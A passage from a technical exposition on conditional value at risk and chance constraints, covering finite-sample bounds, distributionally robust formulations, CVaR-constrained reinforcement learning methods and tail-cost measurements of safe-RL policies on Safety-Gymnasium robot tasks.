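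The 299-trial test has no counterpart for CVaR without some limit on the loss. A loss of M that occurs with probability 0.001 adds about 0.001·M/ε to CVaR, or 2,000 if M = 100,000 and ε = 0.05, but 299 trials miss it with probability 0.74. When they miss it, an upper bound on CVaR computed from the 299 losses can't depend on M. A large enough M therefore makes the bound wrong in about 74% of cases, so it can't hold with 95% confidence. The violation probability doesn't have this problem because the rare event adds at most 0.001 to it, however large M is.

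### A bound for losses with a known maximum

If no loss can exceed b, a CVaR guarantee becomes possible. Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derive one from the whole sampled distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample understates the probability of exceeding a level by at most

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

at every level at once. The worst distribution consistent with this has an extra probability η at the maximum loss b, taken from the smallest losses. For η < ε its CVaR gives the bound

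$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(L)\le\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,b+\Big(1-\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\Big)\,\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{\varepsilon-\eta}(L),$$

where the hat marks the estimate from the sample. If η ≥ ε, the bound is just b.

For example, let b = 100, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, and suppose that the worst 5% of sampled losses all equal 10. The estimated CVaR is then 10 for any N.

| Scenarios N | η | Upper bound on CVaR |
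|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0387 | 79.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.0122 | 32.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.0039 | 17.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0012 | 12.2 |

With fewer than 600 scenarios, the bound is 100, which was known without any data. The minimum number of scenarios grows in proportion to 1/ε², so at ε = 0.01 it is about 15,000. It grows this fast because η is the same at every level of loss, although a sample determines small tail probabilities more precisely than large ones. Other bounds need data only in proportion to 1/ε. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives one whose error depends on CVaR itself instead of the full range of losses, which helps when typical tail losses are far below the maximum.

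*Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) extends the approach to data from a different source, such as a simulator, by adding the largest possible gap between the two distribution functions to η. In the example, a gap of 0.01 raises the bound at 10,000 scenarios from 32 to 50, and even unlimited simulation can't bring it below 28.

A simpler bound is often better for a decision that has already gone through an optimiser. CVaR is at most F(x,t) for every threshold t, so one can fix t in advance (the optimiser's own threshold is a natural choice) and only has to bound the average excess over it. If no fresh loss exceeds t, and the clean trials show that P(L > t) is at most p̄, then

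$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(L)\le t+\frac{\bar p}{\varepsilon}(b-t).$$

With t = 10, b = 100 and 299 clean trials, p̄ is 0.01 and the bound is 28, lower than the 32 the first method gives with 10,000 scenarios. The bound falls to 10.5 with 10,000 clean trials. But if b is 100,000, the bound from 299 trials is about 20,000, so the result can be trusted only as far as the assumed maximum, b, can be.

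To certify $\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(g)\le0$ in this way, the fresh margins must all stay some distance s below zero. If the largest possible violation is M, the condition becomes p̄ ≤ εs/(M + s). At ε = 0.05 and s = 1, this requires 598 clean trials for M = 9 and 5,990 for M = 99.

### Risks rarer than one in N

Counting violations in a sample of N scenarios cannot reliably check even a chance constraint when the violation probability is below about 1/N. Suppose the limit is 0.01% and a decision violates the constraint 0.05% of the time, five times the limit. A sample of 1,000 scenarios has a 61% chance of containing no violations, in which case the decision appears perfectly safe.

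Deo and Murthy's *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* shows the effect on a supply network with 30 distribution centres and 1,000 observed demand scenarios. With gamma demand and one joint constraint, a target of 5% on the sample gave a true violation probability of 10%, and a target of 0.1% gave 3.2%. Tightening the target to 0.001% brought this down only to 3.0%.

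They get past the barrier using the scaling theorem behind the line search. As ε falls, the optimal decisions approach multiples of one another, so they can learn the right mix of capacities at a larger ε, where violations are common. They solve the sampled problem at ε = 0.2, where 1,000 scenarios contain up to 200 violations, and then multiply every capacity by the same factor. The table compares this method with the sampled problem at a target of 0.001%, averaged over 32 repetitions. The Pareto case has γ = 3 and a separate constraint for each centre.

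| Demand | Method | Cost | True violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | Sampled, target 0.001% | 153 | 3.0% |
| Gamma | Extrapolated, factor 1.5 | 151 | 2.0% |
| Gamma | Extrapolated, factor 2.9 | 292 | 0.001% |
| Pareto | Sampled, target 0.001% | 791 | 0.4% |
| Pareto | Extrapolated, factor 15.9 | 701 | 0.07% |
| Pareto | Extrapolated, factor 34.2 | 1,511 | 0.009% |

With a factor of 1.5 for gamma demand and 15.9 for Pareto demand, the extrapolated decisions cost less than the sampled ones and fail less often. With the larger factors, they cost about twice as much as the sampled decisions but bring the violation probability below 0.01%. The extrapolated decisions also come close to the lowest violation probability achievable at their cost. The method does not need a formula for the distribution, but it does need the assumptions of the scaling theorem, such as equally heavy tails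 for all the random quantities. The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the test results because it concerns the logarithm of the violation probability. The logarithms of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴·⁵ differ by only 10%, although the probabilities differ by a factor of about three.

The planner can't tell from the method which factor achieves a given ε. In theory, multiplying capacities by 34.2 when γ = 3 divides the violation probability by 34.2³, or about 40,000. In the test it fell from 22.8% to 0.009%, a factor of only about 2,500, because the starting level was too far from the extreme tail. For gamma demand, the theory instead overestimates the violation probability, predicting about 2% at a factor of 2.9, where the true figure was 0.001%. The true figures are available only because the test used known distributions. With real data and ε far below 1/N, Deo and Murthy say no method can certify the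 result without much stronger assumptions. They therefore suggest fixing a budget and using the extrapolation to minimize the violation probability within it.

### When only the mean and variance are known

Another way to deal with an unknown distribution is to require the constraint to hold for every distribution that fits what is known. Suppose that this is only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a loss L. The largest possible CVaR then follows from the dual form, in which CVaR is the maximum of E[qL] over weights q between 0 and 1/ε with mean 1. For any such q,

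$$E[qL]-\mu=E[(q-1)(L-\mu)]\le\sigma\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(q)} ,$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Since q is at most 1/ε, E[q²] is at most E[q]/ε = 1/ε, and the variance of q is at most 1/ε − 1. Therefore

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(L)\le\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}} .$$

A loss that equals the right-hand side with probability ε and $\mu-\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)}$ otherwise attains this bound. Making the higher value slightly more likely than ε, with a small adjustment to keep μ and σ the same, raises VaR almost to the bound. The worst-case VaR and worst-case CVaR therefore coincide, so replacing the worst-case chance constraint with its CVaR counterpart makes it no more conservative. The VaR half of this result is Cantelli's inequality, which says that a loss exceeds its mean by k or more with probability at most σ²/(σ² + k²).

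For a linear inequality whose coefficients have known mean and covariance, the worst-case constraint has the same form as for normally distributed coefficients, but with a larger multiplier on the standard deviation, so it is convex.

| Multiplier | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, chance constraint | 1.64 | 2.33 | 3.09 |
| Normal, CVaR | 2.06 | 2.67 | 3.37 |
| Any distribution, either constraint | 4.36 | 9.95 | 31.6 |

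Substituting CVaR adds no conservatism here, but only because the chance constraint is already very conservative. The 2013 result by Zymler, Kuhn and Rustem extends this to several linear constraints, provided that the weights on the constraints inside the maximum are chosen optimally.

μ and σ are also estimates. A loss of 1,000 with probability 0.001 adds about 1,000 to the variance, but a sample of 299 observations has a 74% chance of not containing it. In that case, the constraint is guaranteed only for distributions with the estimated variance, and the guarantee doesn't cover the true distribution because its variance is different.

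### Every distribution near the data

A Wasserstein ball of radius θ is the set of distributions within Wasserstein distance θ of the empirical distribution of the observed sample. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other.

Whether a decision satisfies the chance constraint throughout the ball depends on how far scenarios must move to reach the unsafe region, where the limit fails. The shortest way to raise the violation probability to ε is to move the nearest εN scenarios there. If their average distance from the region is D, this uses εD of the radius θ, so the constraint holds when D is at least θ/ε. Hota and colleagues write this condition as a CVaR constraint on the distance to the unsafe region, with θ/ε as an added safety margin.

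In this exact version, a scenario that violates the limit has distance zero. The CVaR approximation gives it a negative distance, which becomes more negative as the violation grows. Chen and colleagues conclude that the approximation is exact if no sampled scenario violates the limit at the optimum, or if ε is at most 1/N.

When a capacity has to cover a random demand, for example, the worst-case CVaR constraint requires it to be at least the sample CVaR of demand plus θ/ε, so this protection takes θ/ε of extra capacity. The values in the table are for a large sample of exponential demand with mean 1 and a radius of θ = 0.1.

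| Capacity required | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint | 3.0 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| CVaR | 4.0 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| CVaR, radius 0.1 | 6.0 | 15.6 | 107.9 |

At ε = 0.001, the radius allows one scenario in a thousand to move by 100, so almost all of the capacity covers demands that nobody has observed. Measuring distance by its root mean square instead of its average penalizes long moves more heavily and reduces the margin to θ/√ε, or about 3.2 in this case. As ε shrinks, this margin still grows far faster than the upper quantile of an exponential demand.

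Deo and Murthy prove that this happens in general: as ε falls, Wasserstein balls of fixed radius and sets based on moments make costs grow like a power of 1/ε, even if the true tails are light. With balls based on relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence), costs grow like a power of 1/ε if the true tails are light and exponentially in 1/ε if they are heavy. In their test with a radius of 0.1, the added cost at ε = 0.05 was 33% for gamma demand and 235% for Pareto demand. At ε = 0.008, it was 120% and 9,067%. Costs stay within a constant factor if each quantity's distribution is known and only the dependence between quantities is uncertain. This may be a realistic compromise, since a single quantity's distribution is much easier to estimate than a joint one.

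A smaller radius allows a better objective value but may exclude the true distribution. In d > 2 dimensions, the type-1 Wasserstein distance between the sample and the true distribution shrinks only about as fast as $N^{-1/d}$, so with ten uncertain quantities, halving it takes about a thousand times as much data. Nemmour, Kremer and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Distributionally Robust Nonlinear Chance-Constrained Optimization with Finite-Sample Guarantee*, observe that people therefore set the radius by computationally intensive cross-validation or by very conservative bounds. They replace the Wasserstein distance with a kernel-based distance, whose estimation error shrinks like 1/√N in any dimension, and set the radius by resampling the data. In an example with 100 draws from a normal distribution, resampling gave a radius of 0.013, while comparing the sample with 10,000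 further draws gave 0.010. They guarantee that the solution violates the robust CVaR constraint by at most an amount of order 1/√N.

### Checking a decision

The following procedure combines these results. It works for any decision that someone can test on new scenarios, including a trained policy.

1. **Set data aside.** Before optimising, reserve scenarios that play no part in choosing the decision, the threshold t, the level or any radius. They should be independent and resemble the conditions of use; 299 consecutive hours of weather are not 299 independent trials.
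2. **Report the violation probability** with its exact binomial upper bound.
3. **Report CVaR** as the average F(x,t) on the reserved data, with t fixed in advance. Give its standard error and the number of points above t, and state any maximum loss that a guarantee relies on.
4. **Add stress cases** for events that the data may lack, and calculate how probable each would have to be to break the constraint.

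Suppose ε = 0.05, t = −5 and there are 2,000 reserved scenarios. Six break the limit, so the estimated violation probability is 0.3%, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.6%. The margin exceeds t in 100 scenarios, and the average excess over all 2,000 is 0.15. The estimated CVaR is therefore −5 + 0.15/0.05 = −2. If the excess has a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of this estimate is 0.67, and an approximate 95% upper bound is −0.9.

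Both constraints appear to hold, but the evidence for the CVaR constraint is much weaker. If violations can be as large as 95, the Thomas and Learned-Miller upper bound on CVaR is over 50. A stress case with a violation of 95 exceeds t by 100, so including it with probability p adds about 100p/0.05 = 2,000p to CVaR, and the constraint fails once p exceeds about 0.1%. An event with a probability of 0.1% has a 14% chance of not appearing in any of the 2,000 reserved scenarios, so whether to accept the decision depends partly on engineers' judgment or historical records of how often such an event occurs.

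## Training a policy under a CVaR constraint

In reinforcement learning, the decision is a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state the system may reach. The policy is usually a neural network. A robot crossing a room, for example, repeatedly observes its position and speed, picks a motor command, earns a reward for progress and incurs a cost for each moment it spends in a hazard, until the episode ends. The rewards add up to the return R and the costs to the episode cost C, and both are random. The designer wants the highest expected return while keeping the cost within a budget d, so the margin is now C − d.

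The budget d can limit the mean cost (E[C] ≤ d), the probability of exceeding d (P(C > d) ≤ ε) or the average cost of the worst episodes (CVaR_ε(C) ≤ d). Most methods limit the mean, which does not determine how the cost is spread across episodes, as Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. The first row of the table is their example, with d = 25 and ε = 0.1.

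| Episode cost | Mean | P(C > 25) | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in 10% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| 26 in 90% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 23.4 | 90% | 26 |
| 1,000 in 5% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 50 | 5% | 500 |
| 100 in 2% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 2 | 2% | 20 |

The mean limit rules out only the third policy, and the chance constraint rules out only the second. The CVaR limit implies the other two and allows only the last policy. Requiring E[C] ≤ εd, which is 2.5 here, is stricter still. Costs are never negative, so the worst fraction ε of episodes can't contribute more than the whole mean. CVaR is therefore at most E[C]/ε, which this requirement keeps at or below d.

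### One training step

The basic method for the CVaR limit comes from Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*. They write CVaR with the minimisation formula and attach a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier, to any excess over the budget. With θ for the policy's parameters, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \max_{\theta,\,t}\ \ E[R]-\lambda\Big(t+\frac1\varepsilon E\big[(C-t)_+\big]-d\Big).$$

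One training step has four parts.

1. **Sample.** Run N episodes with the current policy and record each return $R_j$ and cost $C_j$.
2. **Update t.** Raise t if more than a share ε of the episodes cost at least t, and lower it if fewer do. This moves t towards the current policy's VaR.
3. **Update the policy.** Give each episode the score $R_j-\lambda(C_j-t)_+/\varepsilon$. Then change θ in the direction
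$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\Big(R_j-\frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon}(C_j-t)_+\Big)\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\text{episode } j),$$
which makes actions from high-scoring episodes more likely. The probability of an episode depends on the policy and the environment, but only the policy's part depends on θ, so this step needs no model of the environment.
4. **Update λ.** Raise λ in proportion to $t+\frac{1}{\varepsilon N}\sum_j(C_j-t)_+-d$, or lower it if this is negative, but never below zero.

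Suppose N = 100, ε = 0.05, d = 25 and t = 20, and eight episodes cost more than 20: 22, 24, 26, 28, 30, 40, 60 and 90. The share of episodes above t is 8%, which is more than ε, so t rises. The excesses over 20 total 160, an average of 1.6 across all 100 episodes, so the CVaR estimate in step 4 is 20 + 1.6/0.05 = 52. This is 27 over budget, so λ rises too. The other 92 episodes affect the policy only through their returns. Once t reaches 26, the VaR of this sample, only five episodes exceed it and contribute to the constraint's part of the policy update. The worst episode accounts for 64 of their total excess of 118, which is more than half.

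Chow and colleagues update t fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier λ slowest, so t is already close to VaR when the policy changes, and the policy has roughly settled before λ changes. They prove that the method converges to a locally optimal policy under conditions that include a bound on episode length and the existence of a policy whose CVaR is strictly below the limit.

The method can also be adapted to the chance constraint by dropping the threshold t and giving every episode with C > d the same penalty. With fixed scenarios, gradient methods fail on a chance constraint because a small change in the decision usually leaves every violation indicator unchanged. A policy gradient avoids this problem because the probability of each episode is a smooth function of θ, even though the indicator jumps. The indicator therefore doesn't have to be replaced with the hinge to get a gradient.

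### Mixing policies

CVaR's convexity relied on the decision changing only the loss in each scenario, but a policy also changes the scenarios' probabilities. A neural network would make any of the three limits nonconvex in its parameters, but CVaR loses its convexity even when two policies are combined in the simplest way, by tossing a coin before each episode to choose which one to follow throughout.

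Splitting money between two assets averages their losses in each scenario, so one asset can offset the other. Tossing a coin to choose between two policies gives no such offset, because each episode incurs the full loss of whichever policy is chosen. *Probabilistic risk aversion for generalized rank-dependent functions* (2022) similarly describes how averaging two losses reduces variance, while choosing at random between two distributions increases it.

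CVaR is convex under averaging of losses but concave under mixing of distributions, so the CVaR of a mixture of two policies is at least the average of their separate CVaRs. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) derives this from the minimisation formula. For a fixed t, the expression being minimised is a constant plus an expectation, so its value for the mixture is the average of its values for the two policies. But the mixture must use a single t, while the two policies may reach their minimums at different values of t.

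Let ε = 0.1. Policy A always costs 20, and policy B costs 100 with probability 2% and otherwise nothing.

| Policy | Formula at t = 0 | Formula at t = 20 | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 36 | 20 |
| Even mixture | 110 | 28 | 28 |

The worst tenth of the mixture's episodes consists of 1% of all episodes at 100 and 9% at 20, which average 28. If the CVaR limit is 25, both policies satisfy it but their mixture does not.

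The violation probability is linear in mixtures. It is 0 for A, 2% for B and 1% for the mixture, so any mixture of policies that satisfy the chance constraint satisfies it too. This reverses the situation with fixed scenarios, where CVaR gave the convex constraint and the chance constraint could have a feasible set with gaps. (VaR as a number is neither convex nor concave in the distribution, as *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (2021) notes, but the chance constraint depends only on the probability of exceeding d.)

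*An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (2026) proves that a wider class of risk measures has the same combination of properties, including concavity. Because of this concavity, choosing at random between two policies never gives a lower CVaR than using the better one, so someone who only wants to minimise CVaR has no reason to randomise. Randomising may help under a chance constraint. At ε = 0.1, a designer can choose with equal probability between a high-reward policy that overspends in 20% of episodes and a cautious one that never overspends. The mixture overspends in 10% of episodes and meets the constraint, although half of all episodes run under a policy that would fail it alone.

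### Remaining budget as part of the state

A better policy adjusts its caution during the episode. A robot that has used 24 of its 25 units of budget should avoid hazards that it could risk crossing at the start, but a policy whose only inputs are position and speed can't distinguish the two situations. Adding the remaining budget b to the state fixes this, where b starts at d and decreases by each cost as it occurs. Xu and Mannor tracked running totals in this way for chance-constrained problems in 2011, according to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026).

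An episode breaks the limit exactly when the budget b ends below zero, so the violation probability is a sum of visit frequencies. These are the probabilities that the policy reaches a given state at a given step and takes a given action there. The expected return is also linear in these frequencies, and so are the equations that keep them consistent from one step to the next. If the environment is known and there are finitely many states and budget levels, finding the best randomised policy under a chance constraint is therefore a linear program.

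For CVaR, the budget starts at t instead of d. The amount by which it ends below zero is then $(C-t)_+$, so for a fixed t the CVaR constraint is linear in the visit frequencies too. Bäuerle and Ott introduced this construction in 2011 (*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, 2026). One must then search over t. If costs are whole numbers and d = 25, only the 26 values from 0 to 25 matter, so one can solve a linear program for each and keep the best answer. With continuous costs, the search covers an interval. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), which applies CVaR to rewards, restricts the search to the range of possible totals.

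The larger difficulty is the number of states. One budget with 26 levels makes the table of states 26 times as large, and a second makes it 676 times as large. A neural network can take b as an input and avoid the table, but the CVaR penalty still arrives only at the end of an episode, and only if the episode exceeds t. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* describes this sparse signal as a practical obstacle that often leads people to cap rewards or introduce risk aversion gradually during training.

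### Learning with the chance constraint itself

The linear program needs to know the environment's transition probabilities. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, study how much data it takes to do without them. Let q(s,b,h) be the probability that a policy overspends by the end, given state s, remaining budget b and step h. If the policy takes action a at cost c, then

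$$q(s,b,h)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;q(s',\,b-c,\,h+1),$$

and at the end q is 1 if b is negative and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose that each of the last two steps costs 1 with probability 10%. With nothing left and one step to go, q is 0.1. With one unit left and two steps to go, overspending takes two costs in a row, so q is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

The episodes never end, but a discount factor γ below 1 shrinks later costs. The method therefore stops the calculation at a distant step and reserves part of the budget for the costs after it. It also rounds the starting budget down and every cost up. Each of these changes can only raise the calculated violation probability, so a policy that meets the constraint under this calculation also meets the original constraint.

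To handle the unknown transition probabilities, the method draws n sample transitions for each state-action pair and forms the set of distributions that could plausibly have produced them. It then computes the certificate by repeating the recursion with the worst distribution in each set. If every set contains the true distribution, the certificate is at least the true violation probability for every policy, including one optimised on the same data. Testing many candidate policies on the same data normally invalidates a confidence level, but this one remains valid because it applies to the environment's transition probabilities, which do not depend on the policy.

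The sets also allow for transitions that never appeared in the sample. In the main experiment, an unseen next state can have a probability of up to 2.1% with 1,500 samples per pair and 0.7% with 5,000. These allowances add up over the steps of an episode, which makes the certificate conservative when data are scarce.

Let a be the loss of expected return one is willing to accept, and let ρ be a safety margin. Apart from logarithmic factors and constants, the number of sample transitions needed is

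$$|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3a^2}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\rho^2}\right),$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The result is a policy that satisfies the constraint and comes within a of the best one whose rounded violation probability is at least ρ below the limit. Lu and Yi also prove that no method can need fewer samples in the worst case, again up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the usual price of learning a good policy with no constraint at all, and the second is the price of certifying safety. With γ = 0.95, a = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the second term is a quarter of the first.

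These bounds apply to the number of samples, not to computing time. They assume a planner that can find the best certified policy in a given class. Lu and Yi show that this task is NP-hard for deterministic policies, even when the environment is known and has no randomness. In their proof, each step offers an item for a knapsack, and taking the item earns its value and uses up its weight. This doesn't contradict the linear program, which allows randomised policies and grows with the number of budget levels. The bounds also assume that each action has only a few possible next states and that the learner can sample any state and action at will, which usually means having a simulator.

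In the main experiment, a planner controls a battery in a simulated electricity network with 176 states and five actions. It picks one of 145 charging rules, and the total discounted overload C may exceed a threshold d with probability at most ε = 15%. With up to 1,000 samples per state-action pair, the method certified no policy in any trial. With 1,500 it produced one in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it chose the best feasible rule every time. All 599 policies it produced satisfied the true constraint. A baseline that imposed E[C] ≤ εd produced no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer, and even with perfect knowledge of the environment its best return was 0.2% lower. In a smaller artificial problem with eight decisions, the baseline's return was 11% below the optimum.

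Neither experiment includes a CVaR constraint. Since the baseline's limit on the mean is stricter than the CVaR limit, a CVaR constraint in a known environment would have lost at most 0.2% in one experiment and 11% in the other. The argument for using the chance constraint directly therefore depends more on the theory than on these losses.

Lu and Yi also give a policy-gradient method that needs no table of transitions. On the artificial problem, it trained on 168 million simulated episodes and produced a policy with a return 2.5% below that of the best deterministic policy. They then tested the policy on 602,267 fresh episodes and estimated a violation probability of 12.6%, with an upper bound of 12.8%, below the 13% limit. The algorithm would have returned no policy if the bound had exceeded the limit.

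### Estimating CVaR with a critic

Learning from whole episodes is slow, especially when only a few contain information about the tail. Many methods therefore train a critic, a second network that predicts the future cost from the current state and action, so that every step provides feedback. An ordinary critic predicts only the mean of this cost, but evaluating a CVaR constraint requires some description of its distribution.

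Early methods assumed a normal distribution, for which CVaR is the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) did this, as did Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021 and later extended to use predicted quantiles. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* argues that assuming light tails isn't very restrictive because the penalty for a collision is bounded. But a bounded cost can still be far from normal. Policy B's cost never exceeds 100 and has mean 2 and standard deviation 14. At ε = 0.1, the normal formula gives a CVaR of 26.6, while the true value is 20. It gives 30.9 instead of 40 at ε = 0.05, and 35.9 instead of 100 at ε = 0.02.

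WCSAC adjusts its multiplier during training, and the multiplier can oscillate. In *TRC*, Kim and Oh (2023) instead keep each new policy within a "trust region" around the old one, where data from the old policy are still informative. They derive an upper bound on the new policy's CVaR from the mean and mean square of the old policy's cost. They drop the bound's term for the difference between the two policies, because it would force very small steps, and approximate the rest linearly. If no policy in the region meets the limit, the update only reduces the estimated CVaR. Because of these approximations and the bound's assumption that costs are normally distributed, the algorithm does not guarantee that each update is safe.

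*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps the trust region but replaces the formula based on a normal distribution with Cantelli's inequality, which is stricter and assumes no particular distribution. The second moment of cost it uses depends on the cost accumulated so far, so the state must include this running total here too.

Quantile critics avoid the normal assumption. The network outputs a list of predicted quantiles of the future cost, and the average of the highest ones estimates CVaR. With 32 quantiles, the number in one of Tetteh and Fleming's critics, the top three cover 9.4% of the probability and the top four 12.5%, so the tail at ε = 0.1 is coarse. A network can also predict a 90% quantile above its 95% quantile. CVaR-Constrained Policy Optimization (CVaR-CPO) prevents this by building the list from non-negative increments. (Some methods use less of the predicted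 distribution. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (2023) takes only the mean and mean square from its quantiles.)

CVaR-CPO needs fresh episodes from the current policy for every update. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) adapt the CVaR-CPO critic to reuse old data. They add the remaining budget to the state and adjust t according to how many recent episodes have costs above t. However, their rule for λ compares the budget with t plus the mean episode cost, whereas CVaR is t plus 1/ε times the mean excess over t. At ε = 0.1, the rule's sum is about 40 for policy A and 2 for policy B, although both have a CVaR of 20. The rule therefore doesn't enforce the stated CVaR limit, and it is most lenient towards rare, large costs.

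A correct rule for setting λ can still fail if it relies on the critic. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) criticises WCSAC for setting λ from the critic's risk estimate, because a critic that underestimates tail risk early in training keeps the penalty too low. It instead sets λ from the empirical CVaR of completed episodes.

### CVaR of the episode and CVaR at each state

A critic's CVaR usually differs from the quantity in the constraint, even when the critic's predictions are perfect. Tetteh and Fleming point out that a critic predicts discounted future cost from a given state and action, while the constraint applies to the undiscounted cost of the whole episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 1 at step 500 adds only about 0.007 to the prediction at the start of the episode. The prediction also leaves out costs already incurred, unless the state records them.

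The worst 10% of outcomes from one state also aren't the worst 10% of episodes. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example that also shows how CVaR can make an agent abandon its own plan. Restated in costs, the example has 90% of episodes end at no cost and the other 10% reach a fork, where the agent can accept a sure cost of 2 or take a gamble that costs 1 with probability 90% and 4 with probability 10%.

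At the start, with ε = 0.1, the tail consists of exactly the episodes that reach the fork. Planning to gamble there gives a CVaR of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, which is better than the 2 from planning to take the sure cost. At the fork, however, the worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes have a cost of 4, so an agent that applies ε = 0.1 again switches to the sure cost, which is an example of time inconsistency. If the CVaR budget is 1.5, the original plan satisfies the constraint, but the agent's actual behaviour violates it with a CVaR of 2.

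One solution is to keep judging risk from the start. In the example, this means using ε = 1 at the fork, because every episode that reaches it already belongs to the tail. Adding the remaining budget to the state has the same effect. With t fixed at the start, the agent only has to minimise the expected excess over t. At t = 0, the expected excess at the fork is 1.3 for the gamble and 2 for the sure cost. Only 10% of episodes reach the fork, so both figures are a tenth as large when measured from the start, and the agent prefers the gamble at both points.

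Another approach, used by Chow, Tamar and colleagues in the work that represents CVaR as an adversary's choice of transition probabilities, is to track the changing level ε itself. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that their recursion correctly evaluates a given policy but can fail when used to find the best one. The recursion lets the policy respond to the adversary's choice of level, so the CVaR it computes can be lower than any real policy achieves. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies these limits further.

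Nested CVaR removes the inconsistency by changing the risk measure. It applies CVaR at every step to the next step's CVaR, a definition that *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) writes out for rewards. For step costs c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon\big(c_0+\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(c_1+\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(c_2+\cdots))\big),$$

where each inner CVaR depends on the state reached by then. The agent never wants to abandon its plan, but its caution compounds. If a loss of 5 requires three unlucky steps in a row, each with probability 10%, its probability is 0.1%, yet nested CVaR at ε = 0.1 is 5, as if the loss were certain. In one of Gagne and Dayan's simulations, the agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

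No nesting of this kind reproduces the CVaR of the whole episode. Shapiro and Li cite the result that, among coherent risk measures that depend only on the distribution, an exact match exists only for the mean and the maximum. Nested CVaR is also not always stricter than the CVaR of the episode. Suppose half of all episodes cost 40, and the other half reach a state from which the cost is 100 with probability 5% and otherwise zero. At ε = 0.1, the CVaR in that state is 50, so nested CVaR is 50. But the worst tenth of all episodes consists of 2.5% at 100 and 7.5% at 40, which average 55. With a budget of 52, this policy would satisfy a limit on nested CVaR but violate one on the CVaR of the episode.

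## How trained policies perform in the tail

Training under a CVaR limit involves so many approximations that only a test can show whether the finished policy meets the limit. Most published tests report only the mean episode cost, which leaves the tail unknown. Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail in Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. In the navigation tasks, a robot moves toward goals among hazards for up to 1,000 steps. Each violation adds 1 to the episode cost, and the budget is 25.

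The policies come from five standard algorithms that limit the mean cost. Each finished policy ran for 100 episodes, each with a new layout. The average cost of the ten worst episodes estimates CVaR at ε = 0.1. Each row of the table averages one to four training runs.

| Algorithm | Task | Return | Mean cost | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
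| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The tail averages are 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Even with only ten episodes, sampling error can't explain a gap this large. For an exponential cost, the standard error would be about 13%.

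Eight of the nine rows also exceed the mean limit the algorithms were supposed to enforce, so they are better evidence of failed training than of what a mean limit allows. Only CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization) met the limit, with a mean cost of 19 and a tail cost of 139. The worst tenth of its episodes contributed 13.9 of the 19, almost three-quarters of the total cost, while the other episodes averaged less than 6. It earned about a ninth as much reward as the best policies on the same task.

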